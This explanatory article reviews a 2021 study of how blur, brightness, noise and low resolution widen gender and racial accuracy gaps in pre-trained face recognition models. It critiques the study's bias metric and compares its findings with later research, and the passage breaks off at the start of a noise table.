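# How image distortions widen demographic gaps in pre-trained face recognition: the 2021 study by Majumdar, Mittal, Singh and Vatsa

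## The question, the experiment and the measure of bias

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and judges whether they show the same person. Verification, or 1-to-1 matching, compares one pair of images at a time, as when a phone checks its owner's face before it unlocks. Identification, or 1-to-many matching, searches a collection of known faces for the person in a new image, as police do with a still from a security camera. Engineers call the new image the probe and the known images the gallery in both cases.

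Face recognition software makes more mistakes on poor photographs than on good ones, and often more on some groups of people than on others. Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2021), in *Unravelling the Effect of Image Distortions for Biased Prediction*, asked how the two problems interact. They took four models that other researchers had trained and measured how well each recognised men and women, and white and Black people, on clean photographs. Then they blurred, brightened, shrank or partly covered the photographs, or added noise to them, and measured again. Models that were almost equally accurate for two groups on clean photographs mostly were not on distorted ones. The size of the gap, and sometimes which group was recognised less accurately, depended on the distortion and the model.

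### From two photographs to a decision

A verification model is a neural network that turns a face image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes the face. Training arranges these vectors so that two photographs of one person point in nearly the same direction and photographs of two different people do not. To compare images with vectors $a$ and $b$, the software computes the cosine of the angle between them:

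$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

This similarity score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and lower for all others. Whoever runs the system picks a threshold, and every pair that scores above it counts as a match.

The decision can go wrong in two ways. In a false non-match, two images of the same person score below the threshold, and the phone's owner stays locked out. In a false match, which Majumdar and colleagues call a false accept, images of two different people score above the threshold, and a stranger gets in. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

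Blur can lower one person's match score more than another's. Majumdar and colleagues give example scores from one of their models. A white man's pair of images scored 0.85 with no blur and 0.75 with moderate blur, while a white woman's pair fell from 0.84 to 0.67. If the threshold were 0.70, the software would still recognise the man but miss the woman, although their scores without blur differed by only 0.01. These two people were hand-picked, so the example illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence about men and women in general, which would require thousands of pairs.

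### What researchers knew by 2021

Earlier studies had examined image distortions and demographic bias separately. On distortions, Majumdar and colleagues cite Samil Karahan and colleagues, who found in 2016 that blur, noise and covered regions greatly reduced the performance of three deep face recognition models. In 2017, Klemen Grm and colleagues tested four models on a verification task and found that noise, blur, missing pixels and brightness had large effects. Both studies averaged their results over everyone in the test set.

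The best-known work on differences between groups was a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a face and found that the programs did worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. There was less work on matching faces, which is a different task from guessing gender.

Richa Singh and Mayank Vatsa, two of the 2021 study's four authors, had already co-written a 2018 paper on adversarial attacks, which are changes designed to fool a model, and a 2019 paper on bias. The 2019 paper found that face recognition models lose accuracy on people of a different race or age from those in their training data. *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias* (Singh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) covers both topics but treats them separately, with attacks first and bias second. Its closing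 list of future work includes methods to compute a model's robustness and so assess whether it would behave in a biased way. The 2021 experiment comes close to carrying out that proposal.

Majumdar and colleagues write that they attempt to answer their question "for the first time" in the context of face recognition. The nearest rival is Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, who believed their own work to be the very first to show that subgroups can differ in robustness. They studied image classifiers, including ones that guess an age bracket from a face. For each group they computed the share of images that the model classified correctly and that also lay further than a distance $\tau$ from the nearest decision boundary, the surface at which the model's answer changes:

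$$\hat I_P(\tau)=\frac{|\{(x,y)\in P : d(x)>\tau,\; y=\hat y\}|}{|P|}$$

Here $P$ is the group, $d(x)$ the distance of image $x$ from the boundary, $y$ the true label and $\hat y$ the model's prediction. If the share falls faster for one group as $\tau$ grows, smaller changes are enough to make the model misclassify that group's images. Nobody can compute $d(x)$ exactly for a deep network, so Nanda and colleagues used adversarial attacks to find an upper bound and averaged the model's predictions over noisy copies of the image to find a lower bound. With the second method, they found that images of Black people were less robust than others in every model they tried on one set of face photographs.

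The general idea that two groups can have equal accuracy but unequal robustness was published before the 2021 study, which does not cite it. But Nanda and colleagues did not match faces, and they measured distance to a decision boundary, whereas Majumdar and colleagues applied blur or glare and counted the failures. The 2021 study's claim to be first holds for face matching under everyday distortions, but would not hold for anything much broader.

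### Four models, two datasets, six distortions

The four models are LightCNN-29, SENet50, ResNet50 and ArcFace. The first three are named after network designs, and ArcFace after a training method that forces a wider angle between the vectors of different people. Majumdar and colleagues did not retrain any of them. Details of the models are in a supplement, so readers of the main paper cannot tell how much of a difference between two models comes from their design and how much from their training data.

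The photographs come from two public collections. MORPH (Album-2) has more than 54,000 images of about 13,000 people, labeled by gender and race. MUCT has 3,755 images of 131 men and 146 women, and the study uses it only for gender. Both contain photographs from controlled settings, which suit the experiment because if the original is clean, a drop in accuracy must come from the distortion the experimenters added.

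For each subgroup, Majumdar and colleagues created ten separate sets of image pairs, each with 300 pairs of the same person and 300 pairs of different people. This gave 3,000 same-person pairs each for men, women, white subjects and Black subjects. They balanced race when comparing genders and gender when comparing races. They distorted one image in each pair and left the other clean, to imitate a poor probe image and a good gallery photograph.

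| Distortion | What the experimenters did | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Covered one region of the face | Eyes, nose, mouth, forehead, left cheek, right cheek, area under a protective mask |
| Gaussian blur | Averaged each pixel with its neighbours; a larger σ spreads the average wider | σ from 2.0 to 4.0 in steps of 0.2 |
| Brightness | Multiplied pixel values by a factor β and cut them off at 255, the maximum | β from 1.0 to 3.0 in steps of 0.5 |
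| Gaussian noise | Added a random amount to every pixel | σ from 10 to 40 in steps of 10 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Turned a random share p of pixels fully black or fully white | p from 0.03 to 0.15 in steps of 0.03 |
| Resolution | Shrank the image | 96×96, 64×64, 48×48, 32×32 and 28×28 pixels |

The premise that the models were "initially unbiased" holds better for race than for gender. On clean MORPH photographs, none of the four models had a gap above 0.74 percentage points between white and Black subjects. Only two had a similarly small gap between men and women. LightCNN-29 recognised 100.00% of the men's pairs and 99.83% of the women's, and ArcFace 99.90% and 99.67%. SENet50 recognised 97.90% of the men's pairs and 91.97% of the women's, and ResNet50 98.27% and 93.30%. Majumdar and colleagues mark SENet50 and ResNet50 with an asterisk. In these two models, distortion can only widen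 a gender gap that already existed.

The study calls its two race subgroups "light skin color" and "dark skin color", but it assigns people to them using MORPH's labels "White" and "Black", without measuring skin colour. An alternative was available, since Buolamwini and Gebru had graded their subjects on a six-point scale of skin colour. This matters most for brightness, where readers may be tempted to explain a racial gap by how much light the skin reflects.

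The main tables also have no confidence intervals, though ten separate sets of pairs would have made them easy to compute. A rough substitute is the binomial error for 3,000 pairs per group. Chance alone can produce a gap of about half a point when both groups score near 99%, and about two and a half points when both score near 50%. This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but the same people appear in more than one pair. In MUCT, 3,000 pairs come from 131 men, or about 23 pairs per man, so the true uncertainty there is larger. Most of the study's striking gaps are far outside these margins, but LightCNN-29's gap between men and women on clean images is only five missed pairs in one group and none in the other.

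### What "verification accuracy" counts

Majumdar and colleagues report "verification accuracy" at a false accept rate of 0.01 but do not define the term further. Accuracy usually means the share of all pairs, same-person and different-person, that the model gets right. That cannot be the meaning here, because ResNet50 scores 1.87% for white subjects and 0.93% for Black subjects under strong brightness. Half of the pairs show different people, and a threshold that accepts 1% of those pairs gets the other 99% right, so accuracy over all pairs could not fall below 49.5%.

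The figures make sense as a true accept rate, which is the share of same-person pairs the model recognises when the threshold accepts 1% of different-person pairs. This is an inference, supported by the fact that nearly every value in the tables is a multiple of 1/3000 and each subgroup has 3,000 same-person pairs. The "0.01" must also mean 1% rather than 0.01%, because each set has only 300 different-person pairs, and 0.01% of 300 is far less than one pair. On this reading, a model that guesses would score about 1%, as ResNet50 did under strong brightness, because it would accept both kinds of pair at the same rate.

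The tables therefore report only false non-matches, and do not show whether distortion makes the models confuse two different women more often than two different men. Majumdar and colleagues also do not state whether they set one threshold for everybody or one for each subgroup, or whether they reset it for each level of distortion. If each subgroup has its own threshold, both groups have 1% false matches by construction, and the table shows a fair comparison that few deployed systems would reproduce. With a common threshold, one group might have 1.8% false matches and the other 0.2%, so a group's high score in the table could result from the model too readily accepting images of different members as the same person.

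A test of British police software shows how much a table of this kind can leave out. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers ran photographs of 401 volunteers against a gallery of about 180,000 images, using the Cognitec program that police use to search the Police National Database. Because this is identification, the two errors take a slightly different form. The search can fail to return a person who is in the gallery, or it can return somebody else when the person is not there.

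Which group does worst, and by which error, depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the program found the right person in 98.7% of searches for white subjects, 99.4% for Asian subjects and 99.2% for Black subjects. When the person was absent from the gallery, it returned a wrong candidate in 0.04% of searches for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. For Black women the rate was 9.9%. The standard error of the white figure is as large as the figure itself, so a ratio between the groups would be unreliable, but the difference is statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false positives, but the groups differed more in how often the program found the right person, which it did for 97.9% of Asian, 91.3% of white and 86.9% of Black subjects.

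This test used photographs in good focus, so it does not bear on distortion directly. It also used an old version of the program, which Cognitec released in 2020 and has updated several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The British government announced in its *Summary* (2025) of the test that it had bought a replacement. In November 2026 police inspectors still found that an algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities and that officers uploaded blurred probe images, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report.

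### Degree of Bias and its blind spots

To put a single number on the gap between groups, Majumdar and colleagues use the Degree of Bias (DoB), the standard deviation of accuracy across subgroups. Every comparison in their main tables has two subgroups, and then the formula collapses. Call the two accuracies $A$ and $B$. Their mean is $(A+B)/2$, and each lies $|A-B|/2$ away from it. The two squared deviations add up to $(A-B)^2/2$. The sample standard deviation divides that sum by the number of groups minus one, which is 1, and takes the root:

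$$\text{DoB}=\frac{|A-B|}{\sqrt 2}$$

Under the strongest blur, LightCNN-29 recognises 84.70% of the men's pairs and 72.27% of the women's, a gap of 12.43 points. Dividing that gap by 1.414 gives 8.79, the DoB in the table. This matches the form of the standard deviation that divides the sum of squared deviations by one. The other common form divides by two and would give 6.22. Multiplying DoB by 1.414 therefore gives the gap in percentage points.

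With two groups, then, DoB gives no more information than the difference between their recognition rates, and it leaves out how well the model performs, among other things. Under salt-and-pepper noise with 3% of pixels corrupted, ArcFace recognises 71.70% of the men's pairs and 55.86% of the women's, a DoB of 11.20. With 9% corrupted, DoB falls to 0.00, which indicates perfect fairness, even though the model now recognises only 3.66% of each group's pairs.

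DoB also doesn't show which group does better. At 32×32 pixels, ArcFace does better on men (69.43% against 62.00%), with a DoB of 5.25. At 28×28, it does better on women (13.87% against 9.63%), with a DoB of 3.00. Someone who read only the DoB rows would think the gap had shrunk and miss that it had reversed. Both rates at 28×28 are so low that the reversal matters little in practice, but a summary of bias should show it.

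The difference between two groups' error rates can grow while the ratio between them shrinks. At blur σ = 3.0, LightCNN-29 misses 1.17% of the men's pairs and 3.60% of the women's, so a woman is 3.1 times as likely as a man to go unrecognised. At σ = 4.0 the misses are 15.30% and 27.73%, a factor of 1.8. Over the same range DoB, which is based on the difference, climbs from 1.72 to 8.79. It is therefore correct to say either that the bias grew fivefold or that it shrank by almost half. The difference is the better guide to how many extra women a system would turn away, and the ratio to how unevenly it spreads its errors. When accuracy falls from near 100%, the difference can grow a lot even if the ratio shrinks, so DoB rises under distortion partly because overall accuracy falls.

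Joshi, Suau and colleagues (2022), in *Fair SA*, a paper from Apple, tried to fix some of this by measuring bias as distortion increases. They applied nine distortions at increasing strength to about 20,000 celebrity photographs and tested four models, none of which shares a name with a model in the 2021 study. At each strength, they took the true accept rate at 1% false accepts for one subgroup, such as men or people with pale skin, and subtracted the rate for everybody else. A model's score for that subgroup and distortion is the area under the curve of these differences plotted against strength. The sign of the area shows which side the model favours.

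The summary changed the ranking of the models. OpenFace had the smallest gaps on undistorted photographs but the largest over the full range of distortions, which is good independent evidence that a test on clean images can mislead. Joshi and colleagues also encountered the problem of equal failure. In a second task, matching a distorted image to its own original, FaceNet's bias first rose and then fell as motion blur increased, probably because the model could by then hardly recognise anyone. They therefore advise reading fairness together with robustness. A signed area can also hide bias. If a curve crosses zero, as ArcFace's would between 32×32 and 28×28 pixels, the parts above and below zero cancel, so a model that is unfair to men at one distortion strength and to women at another can appear fair to both.

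## Blur and low resolution

Blur reduced recognition of women more than of men in all four models. The table shows the percentage of same-person MORPH pairs each model recognised at four of the blur levels Majumdar and colleagues report, with men before the slash and women after it.

| Blur (σ) | LightCNN-29 | ArcFace | SENet50 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.00 / 99.83 | 99.90 / 99.67 | 97.90 / 91.97 | 98.27 / 93.30 |
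| 2.0 | 99.83 / 99.40 | 99.70 / 98.07 | 91.23 / 79.40 | 94.30 / 89.80 |
| 3.0 | 98.83 / 96.40 | 97.07 / 92.67 | 74.00 / 61.70 | 82.83 / 73.40 |
| 4.0 | 84.70 / 72.27 | 81.07 / 63.53 | 50.57 / 35.57 | 52.27 / 33.77 |

ArcFace's gap between men and women grew from 0.23 percentage points on clean photographs to 17.54 under the strongest blur, and LightCNN-29's grew from 0.17 to 12.43. Both gaps widened with each reported increase in blur.

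SENet50's gap grew from 5.93 points (DoB 4.19) to 15.00, and ResNet50's grew from 4.97 points (DoB 3.51) to 18.50, but neither grew steadily. SENet50's gap had doubled by σ = 2.0, then stayed between 10.9 and 12.3 points up to σ = 3.4, while the model lost about 30 more points of accuracy in both groups. ResNet50's gap dipped to 4.50 before it grew, though the dip is small enough to be chance.

Majumdar and colleagues saw the same pattern on MUCT, where most of the errors under blur involved women. The gap between races also widened, and accuracy fell more for white subjects than for Black subjects. The figures for race are in the supplement.

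### How near-perfect scores can hide a gap

Two groups can both score near 100% and still differ in how far their pairs lie above the threshold. Suppose same-person scores follow a bell curve in each group, with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. If the threshold is $t$, the share of pairs the model recognises is

$$R=\Phi(m),\qquad m=\frac{\mu-t}{s}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $m$ is the group's margin, measured in standard deviations. Give men a margin of 4 and women a margin of 3. The model misses 0.003% of the men's pairs and 0.13% of the women's, a difference that a test with 3,000 pairs per group would barely register. Now let blur lower everybody's scores by 2.5 standard deviations. The misses become 6.7% and 30.9%. Blur had the same effect on both groups' scores, yet the gap went from about a tenth of a point to 24 points.

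The formula also works backwards, from a recognition rate to a margin. Applied to the 2021 results, it gives the following lead of men over women, in standard deviations:

| Blur (σ) | LightCNN-29 | ArcFace | SENet50 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no estimate (no man missed) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

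The lead does not grow steadily with blur in any model, and in SENet50 and ResNet50 it ends smaller than it began. The calculation is rough because real scores may not follow a bell curve and ArcFace's figure for clean photographs rests on 13 missed pairs. But it suggests that blur mostly exposed an existing difference by pushing everyone's scores down toward the threshold. A stricter threshold on clean photographs would probably have revealed the gap without any blur.

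### Shrinking the image

Down to 64×64 pixels, no model lost more than about one point in either group. Below that, the four models behaved very differently (men / women again):

| Pixels | LightCNN-29 | ArcFace | SENet50 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48×48 | 99.93 / 99.67 | 99.37 / 95.80 | 94.80 / 87.00 | 94.60 / 90.10 |
| 32×32 | 99.70 / 98.63 | 69.43 / 62.00 | 82.87 / 65.80 | 81.40 / 67.93 |
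| 28×28 | 98.93 / 95.17 | 9.63 / 13.87 | 65.13 / 44.50 | 63.83 / 45.30 |

At 28×28, DoB reaches 14.59 for SENet50 and 13.10 for ResNet50, compared with 2.66 for LightCNN-29 and 3.00 for ArcFace. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that low resolution introduces less bias in LightCNN-29 and ArcFace. ArcFace's DoB is low, however, because the model again fails about equally across groups. Between 48×48 and 28×28, it also lost almost as many points on Black subjects (86.70) as on white subjects (87.73).

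LightCNN-29 has a low DoB because it still recognises nearly everyone, but its few errors are split less evenly between men and women than SENet50's. At 28×28 it misses 4.83% of the women's pairs and 1.07% of the men's, so a woman is 4.5 times as likely to go unrecognised, compared with 1.6 times for SENet50. Men's margin exceeds women's by about 0.6 standard deviations in LightCNN-29 and 0.5 in SENet50 and ResNet50. LightCNN-29 is still the best of the four models for small images because of its accuracy.

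File compression also removes fine detail, and here too the gaps are largest where recognition fails. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, Hurtik and Sochor (2026) compressed face images to 1,024 bytes for the software company Innovatrics. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. JPEG 2000, the format that preserved identity worst, widened the gap between skin tones by 3.4 to 5.0 points in three face recognition models. No other format widened it by more than 1.7 points. At 512 bytes, ordinary JPEG preserved identity so poorly that its equal error rate was 33.4% on one dataset, where the gap between ethnic groups reached 8.3 to 12.3 points. They found that performance did not worsen steadily from lighter to darker skin.

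### Searching a gallery with a poor photograph

In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) tested identification instead, also on MORPH. They used each person's latest photograph as the probe and put the older ones in the gallery. A probe's mated score is its highest similarity to another image of the same person, and its non-mated score is its highest similarity to an image of anyone else. If the non-mated score is higher, the search ranks the wrong person first, which counts as a false identification.

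Modern models make so few such errors on clean MORPH images that Bhatta and colleagues compared the distance between the two sets of scores instead:

$$d'=\frac{|\mu_M-\mu_N|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_M^2+\sigma_N^2)/2}}$$

Here $\mu_M$ and $\sigma_M$ are the mean and standard deviation of the mated scores, and $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ are those of the non-mated scores. With 2,797 people per group and one gallery image each, ArcFace had a $d'$ of 9.55 for Black men, 8.43 for white men, 6.84 for white women and 6.82 for Black women. Men's mated and non-mated scores were therefore better separated than women's before any distortion, which is consistent with the margins calculated from the 2021 results.

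Bhatta and colleagues then blurred the probes, with σ from 1 to 5, and in a separate test shrank them from 224×224 pixels to as little as 28×28. Similarity scores between images of the same person fell, while scores between images of different people barely changed. With ArcFace, the false identification rate exceeded 1% at σ = 5 and 10% at 28×28 for both white and Black women. The gap between men and women was much larger than the gap between Black and white people. AdaFace and MagFace, which account for image quality in training, showed the same pattern.

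These results also cast doubt on ArcFace's collapse in the 2021 study, where it missed 86% of the women's pairs at a threshold that lets through 1% of strangers. Bhatta and colleagues tested ArcFace on a harder task, ranking the right woman first among thousands, yet they describe the error rate at 28×28 only as "more than 10%". The two copies of ArcFace had different training data, and the images may have differed as well. Bhatta and colleagues shrank faces they had already cropped and aligned. Majumdar and colleagues do not state in their main paper whether they shrank the face or the whole photograph, which would have left fewer pixels in the face.

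In March 2026, Gabriella Pangelinan, Michael King and Kevin Bowyer, three of the 2023 study's four authors, extended the work to low-quality gallery images in *When Probe and Gallery are Low Quality*, a paper at CVF's *5th Workshop on Image/Video/Audio Quality Assessment in Computer Vision*. The subtitle describes the result as "decreasing accuracy and increasing demographic disparities". *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) cites this paper and two earlier ones for false identification rates "upwards of 20%" when the probe, the gallery or both are low-quality. It also cites the paper for the finding that shrinking a face to 18×18 pixels does about as much harm as blur with σ = 4.

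Their own experiment tests only Black men, so it can't measure a demographic gap, but it shows how low resolution affects accuracy at a fixed threshold. They set the threshold at 0.495 on clean photographs. With two gallery images per person, the search correctly accepted 99.8% of probes from people in the gallery. With 14×14 probes, it correctly accepted only 0.9%, and it accepted none from people absent from the gallery. Lowering the threshold to 0.322 raised the correct acceptance rate to 64.4%, but the search then also accepted a candidate for about 35% of the people who were absent.

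Pangelinan and colleagues propose a method that uses no threshold. They run ten separately trained copies of AdaFace and accept a candidate only if all ten rank the same person first. At 14×14 pixels, the method accepted a candidate for 33.0% of the probes showing people in the gallery and 1.6% of those showing people outside it. It misses more people than the lowered threshold does, but it seldom identifies the wrong person.

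### Why the racial gap may change direction

In the 2021 study, blur reduced accuracy more for white subjects. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra found nearly the reverse in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025). They generated 50,000 artificial faces with the image generator StyleGAN3 and labeled each by race and gender with the program FairFace. In each of 256 rounds, they searched a gallery of 167 faces with 167 probes, 83 of which had a match. They tested horizontal motion blur, reduced resolution and other distortions on ArcFace, using the threshold its developers recommend.

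Missed matches rose as the images got worse, most of all under blur and low resolution, and the gaps in missed matches between groups widened. Black and Asian women had the most missed matches. False matches were most common near the original image quality and became rarer with distortion, so the gaps in false matches shrank. Black women had the most false matches in many conditions, and white men often had the fewest. The highest false-match rate was about a twentieth of the highest missed-match rate.

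The MORPH dataset may explain much of the direction of the gap in the 2021 study. Bhatta and colleagues also measured $d'$ for 1-to-1 matching on clean MORPH photographs. ArcFace separated same-person from different-person pairs better for Black men than for white men (9.94 against 9.21) and about equally well for Black and white women (8.40 and 8.35). If blur lowers everyone's scores by a similar amount, the group with less separation to begin with would lose more, and in MORPH that group would be white subjects.

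The type of error measured also matters. NIST, the US institute that tests face recognition programs, points out that a deployed system usually cannot adjust to the person in the photograph. It therefore normally has one threshold for everybody. With one threshold on clean MORPH images, Bhatta and colleagues found the fewest false matches among white men, followed by Black men, white women and Black women. The 2021 tables leave out false matches, so they could not show this pattern.

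Cuellar and colleagues found more *missed* matches among Black women, which a common threshold does not explain. Their use of artificial faces is a likelier cause. Each probe was a distorted copy of the gallery image, so the test measured how far a distortion moves one image's vector and left out ordinary differences between two photographs of the same person, such as age or expression. FairFace labelled only about 5% of the usable faces as Black, and Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that a generator may produce too narrow a range of faces. Their race labels are also a program's predictions, whereas MORPH's come from public records. Running both sets of faces through one model, with the same blur and threshold, would show how much each difference contributes. Until someone does that, the evidence that blur and low resolution cause more missed matches for women than for men is much stronger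 than the evidence for any claim about race.

### Enhancing the image

The first remedy Majumdar and colleagues propose is to improve the image before giving it to the recognition model, by removing noise or restoring detail with a generative model. They "assert" that this will raise accuracy and narrow the gap, but they do not test it. The reasoning is sound if enhancement works, because raising same-person scores well above the threshold should bring both groups back toward 100% accuracy.

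Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, tested whether it does. They trained a super-resolution network to turn a 32×32 face into a 112×112 one. Besides matching the pixels of the true large image $x_{HR}$, the network had to preserve identity:

$$\mathcal{L}=\ell_1\big(SR(x_{LR}),x_{HR}\big)+\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\phi(SR(x_{LR})),\phi(x_{HR})\big)\Big)$$

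The first term is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the enlarged image $SR(x_{LR})$ and the true one. The second term penalises any angle between the vectors $\phi$ that a face recognition model computes from the two images, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

They then searched TinyFace, a collection of faces originally captured at low resolution, with a gallery of about 157,000 images. The baseline was direct feed, which enlarges the small image by ordinary interpolation before it goes into the model. With direct feed, the stronger of two models ranked the right person first in 71.08% of searches. Super-resolution cut this to 52.23%, and adding a second network, which adapts the enlarged image to the recognition model, raised it to 63.95%. In the smaller model, super-resolution alone lowered the rate from 59.66% to 44.02%. The enlarged faces looked plausible and resembled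 the person, but that did not help the model recognise them.

A network cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded, so it fills in features typical of the faces in its training data. Cuellar and colleagues mention a documented case in which a police officer did much the same by hand, pasting facial features from high-resolution images onto a poor photograph of a suspect before running a search.

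Luevano and colleagues found that super-resolution did not give the promised gain in accuracy in their set-up, but they did not test its effect on the gap between demographic groups. They did compare groups when they trained the recognition model itself on shrunken images. For the smaller model, training at 56 pixels improved results on TinyFace. Training at 28 pixels gave the best results on artificially shrunken photographs but the worst on TinyFace, below even ordinary training. This is a reason for caution about the 2021 study and the study by Bhatta and colleagues, which both used good photographs that had been artificially shrunk.

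The group comparison used RFW, a set of face pairs from four groups, with one threshold per model. The table gives the percentage of different-person pairs that each version of the smaller model falsely matched.

| Test images | Training images | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | Full size | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Full size | 56 px | 1.10 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
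| Full size | 28 px | 1.37 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 56 px | Full size | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 56 px | 56 px | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 56 px | 28 px | 1.31 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| 28 px | Full size | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 28 px | 56 px | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 28 px | 28 px | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

A rate of 0.03% is one pair out of 3,000, so ratios to the Caucasian group are almost meaningless. Luevano and colleagues summarise inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all four rates are equal, and find that low-resolution training sometimes lowers it and sometimes raises it. But both kinds of low-resolution training increased false matches in the African group at all three test sizes, and roughly doubled them for 28-pixel test images.

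## Brightness and noise

Blur seems to have lowered everyone's scores by a similar amount, but brightness did much more damage to white subjects than to Black subjects. Majumdar and colleagues brightened each pixel value $p$ by a factor β, with 255 as the ceiling:

$$p'=\min(255,\ \beta p)$$

At β = 1.5, neighbouring light pixels with values of 180 and 200 both become white (255), because 180 would already reach 270, and the difference between them is lost. Neighbouring dark pixels with values of 110 and 120 become 165 and 180, so they stay distinct. Detail is lost in all pixels above 255/β, which is 170 at β = 1.5, about 127 at β = 2.0 and 102 at β = 2.5.

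Light skin starts closer to the maximum pixel value of 255. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) measured the brightness of facial skin in MORPH photographs of women. Across three types of lighting, the median pixel value ranged from 179 to 196 for white women and from 118 to 137 for Black women. At β = 1.5, more than half the skin in a typical white woman's photograph turns flat white, while a typical Black woman's photograph reaches that point when β is about 2. These figures are rough, because the measurements are in shades of grey and the red, green and blue values of a colour photograph do not all reach 255 together.

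The recognition rates follow the same order (white subjects / Black subjects, in per cent):

| Brightness (β) | LightCNN-29 | ArcFace | SENet50 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100.00 / 100.00 | 99.97 / 99.93 | 98.53 / 99.27 | 98.80 / 99.17 |
| 1.5 | 99.63 / 99.83 | 91.93 / 99.40 | 70.77 / 91.93 | 28.03 / 79.30 |
| 2.0 | 87.27 / 96.37 | 43.83 / 85.50 | 26.50 / 38.23 | 2.57 / 3.80 |
| 2.5 | 52.60 / 79.40 | 16.07 / 60.07 | 11.33 / 11.70 | 1.87 / 0.93 |

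On clean photographs, ArcFace missed one white pair and two Black pairs out of 3,000 pairs per group. At β = 2.5, the gap between the two groups was 44 points. ResNet50 failed at a lower β. Its DoB rose from 0.26 to 36.25 at β = 1.5, the widest gap in the study's main tables. It then fell to 0.87 at β = 2.0 because the model recognised hardly anyone in either group.

Converted into margins, as the blur results were, these rates show that on clean photographs neither racial group led by more than 0.3 standard deviations in any model that missed pairs in both groups. At β = 1.5, Black subjects led by 1.1 in ArcFace and 1.4 in ResNet50, and in ArcFace the lead was still 1.2 at β = 2.5. Brightness thus created a new difference between races, whereas blur mostly exposed an existing difference between men and women. Women also lost more accuracy than men as brightness rose, as their smaller margin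 on clean photographs would predict.

Every brightness factor in the experiment was 1 or higher, so the results do not cover underexposure, the usual problem with security cameras at night. Dark skin is closer to the bottom of the brightness scale, so darkening might reverse the racial gap.

Cuellar and colleagues did test darkening, but they classed it as a change in contrast. Their "contrast" distortion multiplies each pixel by a factor between 0.25 and 4 and caps the result at 255, so it corresponds to the 2021 study's "brightness". Their "brightness" distortion adds a constant of up to 100 to every pixel. Both distortions affected missed matches less than blur or low resolution did, but low contrast or high brightness could produce many false matches.

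### Lighting in the original photographs

Many of the original MORPH photographs of white women are already overexposed. In 2,197 of the 10,941 that Pangelinan and colleagues examined, at least a quarter of the facial skin had pixel values above 240. The racial gap in the 2021 study may therefore come partly from how police photographers lit the people in MORPH. If the white subjects had been photographed in softer light, their images could have been brightened more before their skin turned white.

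Pangelinan and colleagues wanted to know whether better lighting would narrow the gap on undistorted photographs. Using a model trained with a version of the ArcFace method, they found that same-person pairs of white women scored about 0.72 on average and those of Black women about 0.76. They measured the distance between these two sets of scores with $d'$, so zero would mean no gap. The starting value was about 0.52. They then selected pairs by lighting in three ways:

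| Pairs selected from each group | White women's mean score | Black women's mean score | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs whose two photographs have nearly equal median brightness | +4.2% | +1.4% | −46.8% |
| 3,000 pairs of well-lit photographs | +4.7% | +1.3% | −57.6% |
| 1,000 well-lit pairs matched across races by their spread of brightness | +5.9% | +3.7% | −30.6% |

Majumdar and colleagues judged a photograph well lit if a graph of its skin brightness had two or more peaks. A single peak tended to mean poor lighting. In photographs of white women, that peak was usually close to pure white, while in photographs of Black women it could also be at the dark end of the scale.

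All three selections narrowed the gap by raising both groups' scores. But Pangelinan and colleagues selected existing photographs rather than relighting them, so two photographs with the same brightness may also come from the same camera or from dates close together, and either would raise their score. The test included only women, to avoid the effect of facial hair, and only same-person pairs.

An earlier study from the same group, which they summarise, found that photographs of two different people were more likely to produce a false match when both were overexposed or both were underexposed. A large difference in exposure made false matches rarer but missed matches more common. The 2021 study brightened only one photograph in each pair, so its missed matches reflect both lost detail and mismatched lighting.

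### Two kinds of noise

Gaussian noise changes every pixel, typically by about σ, while salt-and-pepper noise changes only a share $p$ of them but turns those fully black or white. A mid-grey pixel then moves by about 128, which makes the root-mean-square change across a grey image about $128\sqrt{p}$. At $p$ = 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09 that comes to 22, 31 and 38, close to the Gaussian levels of 20, 30 and 40 in the study's main table. The two kinds of noise can therefore be compared almost row by row (men / women, in per cent):

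| Noise | LightCNN-29 | ArcFace | SENet50 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
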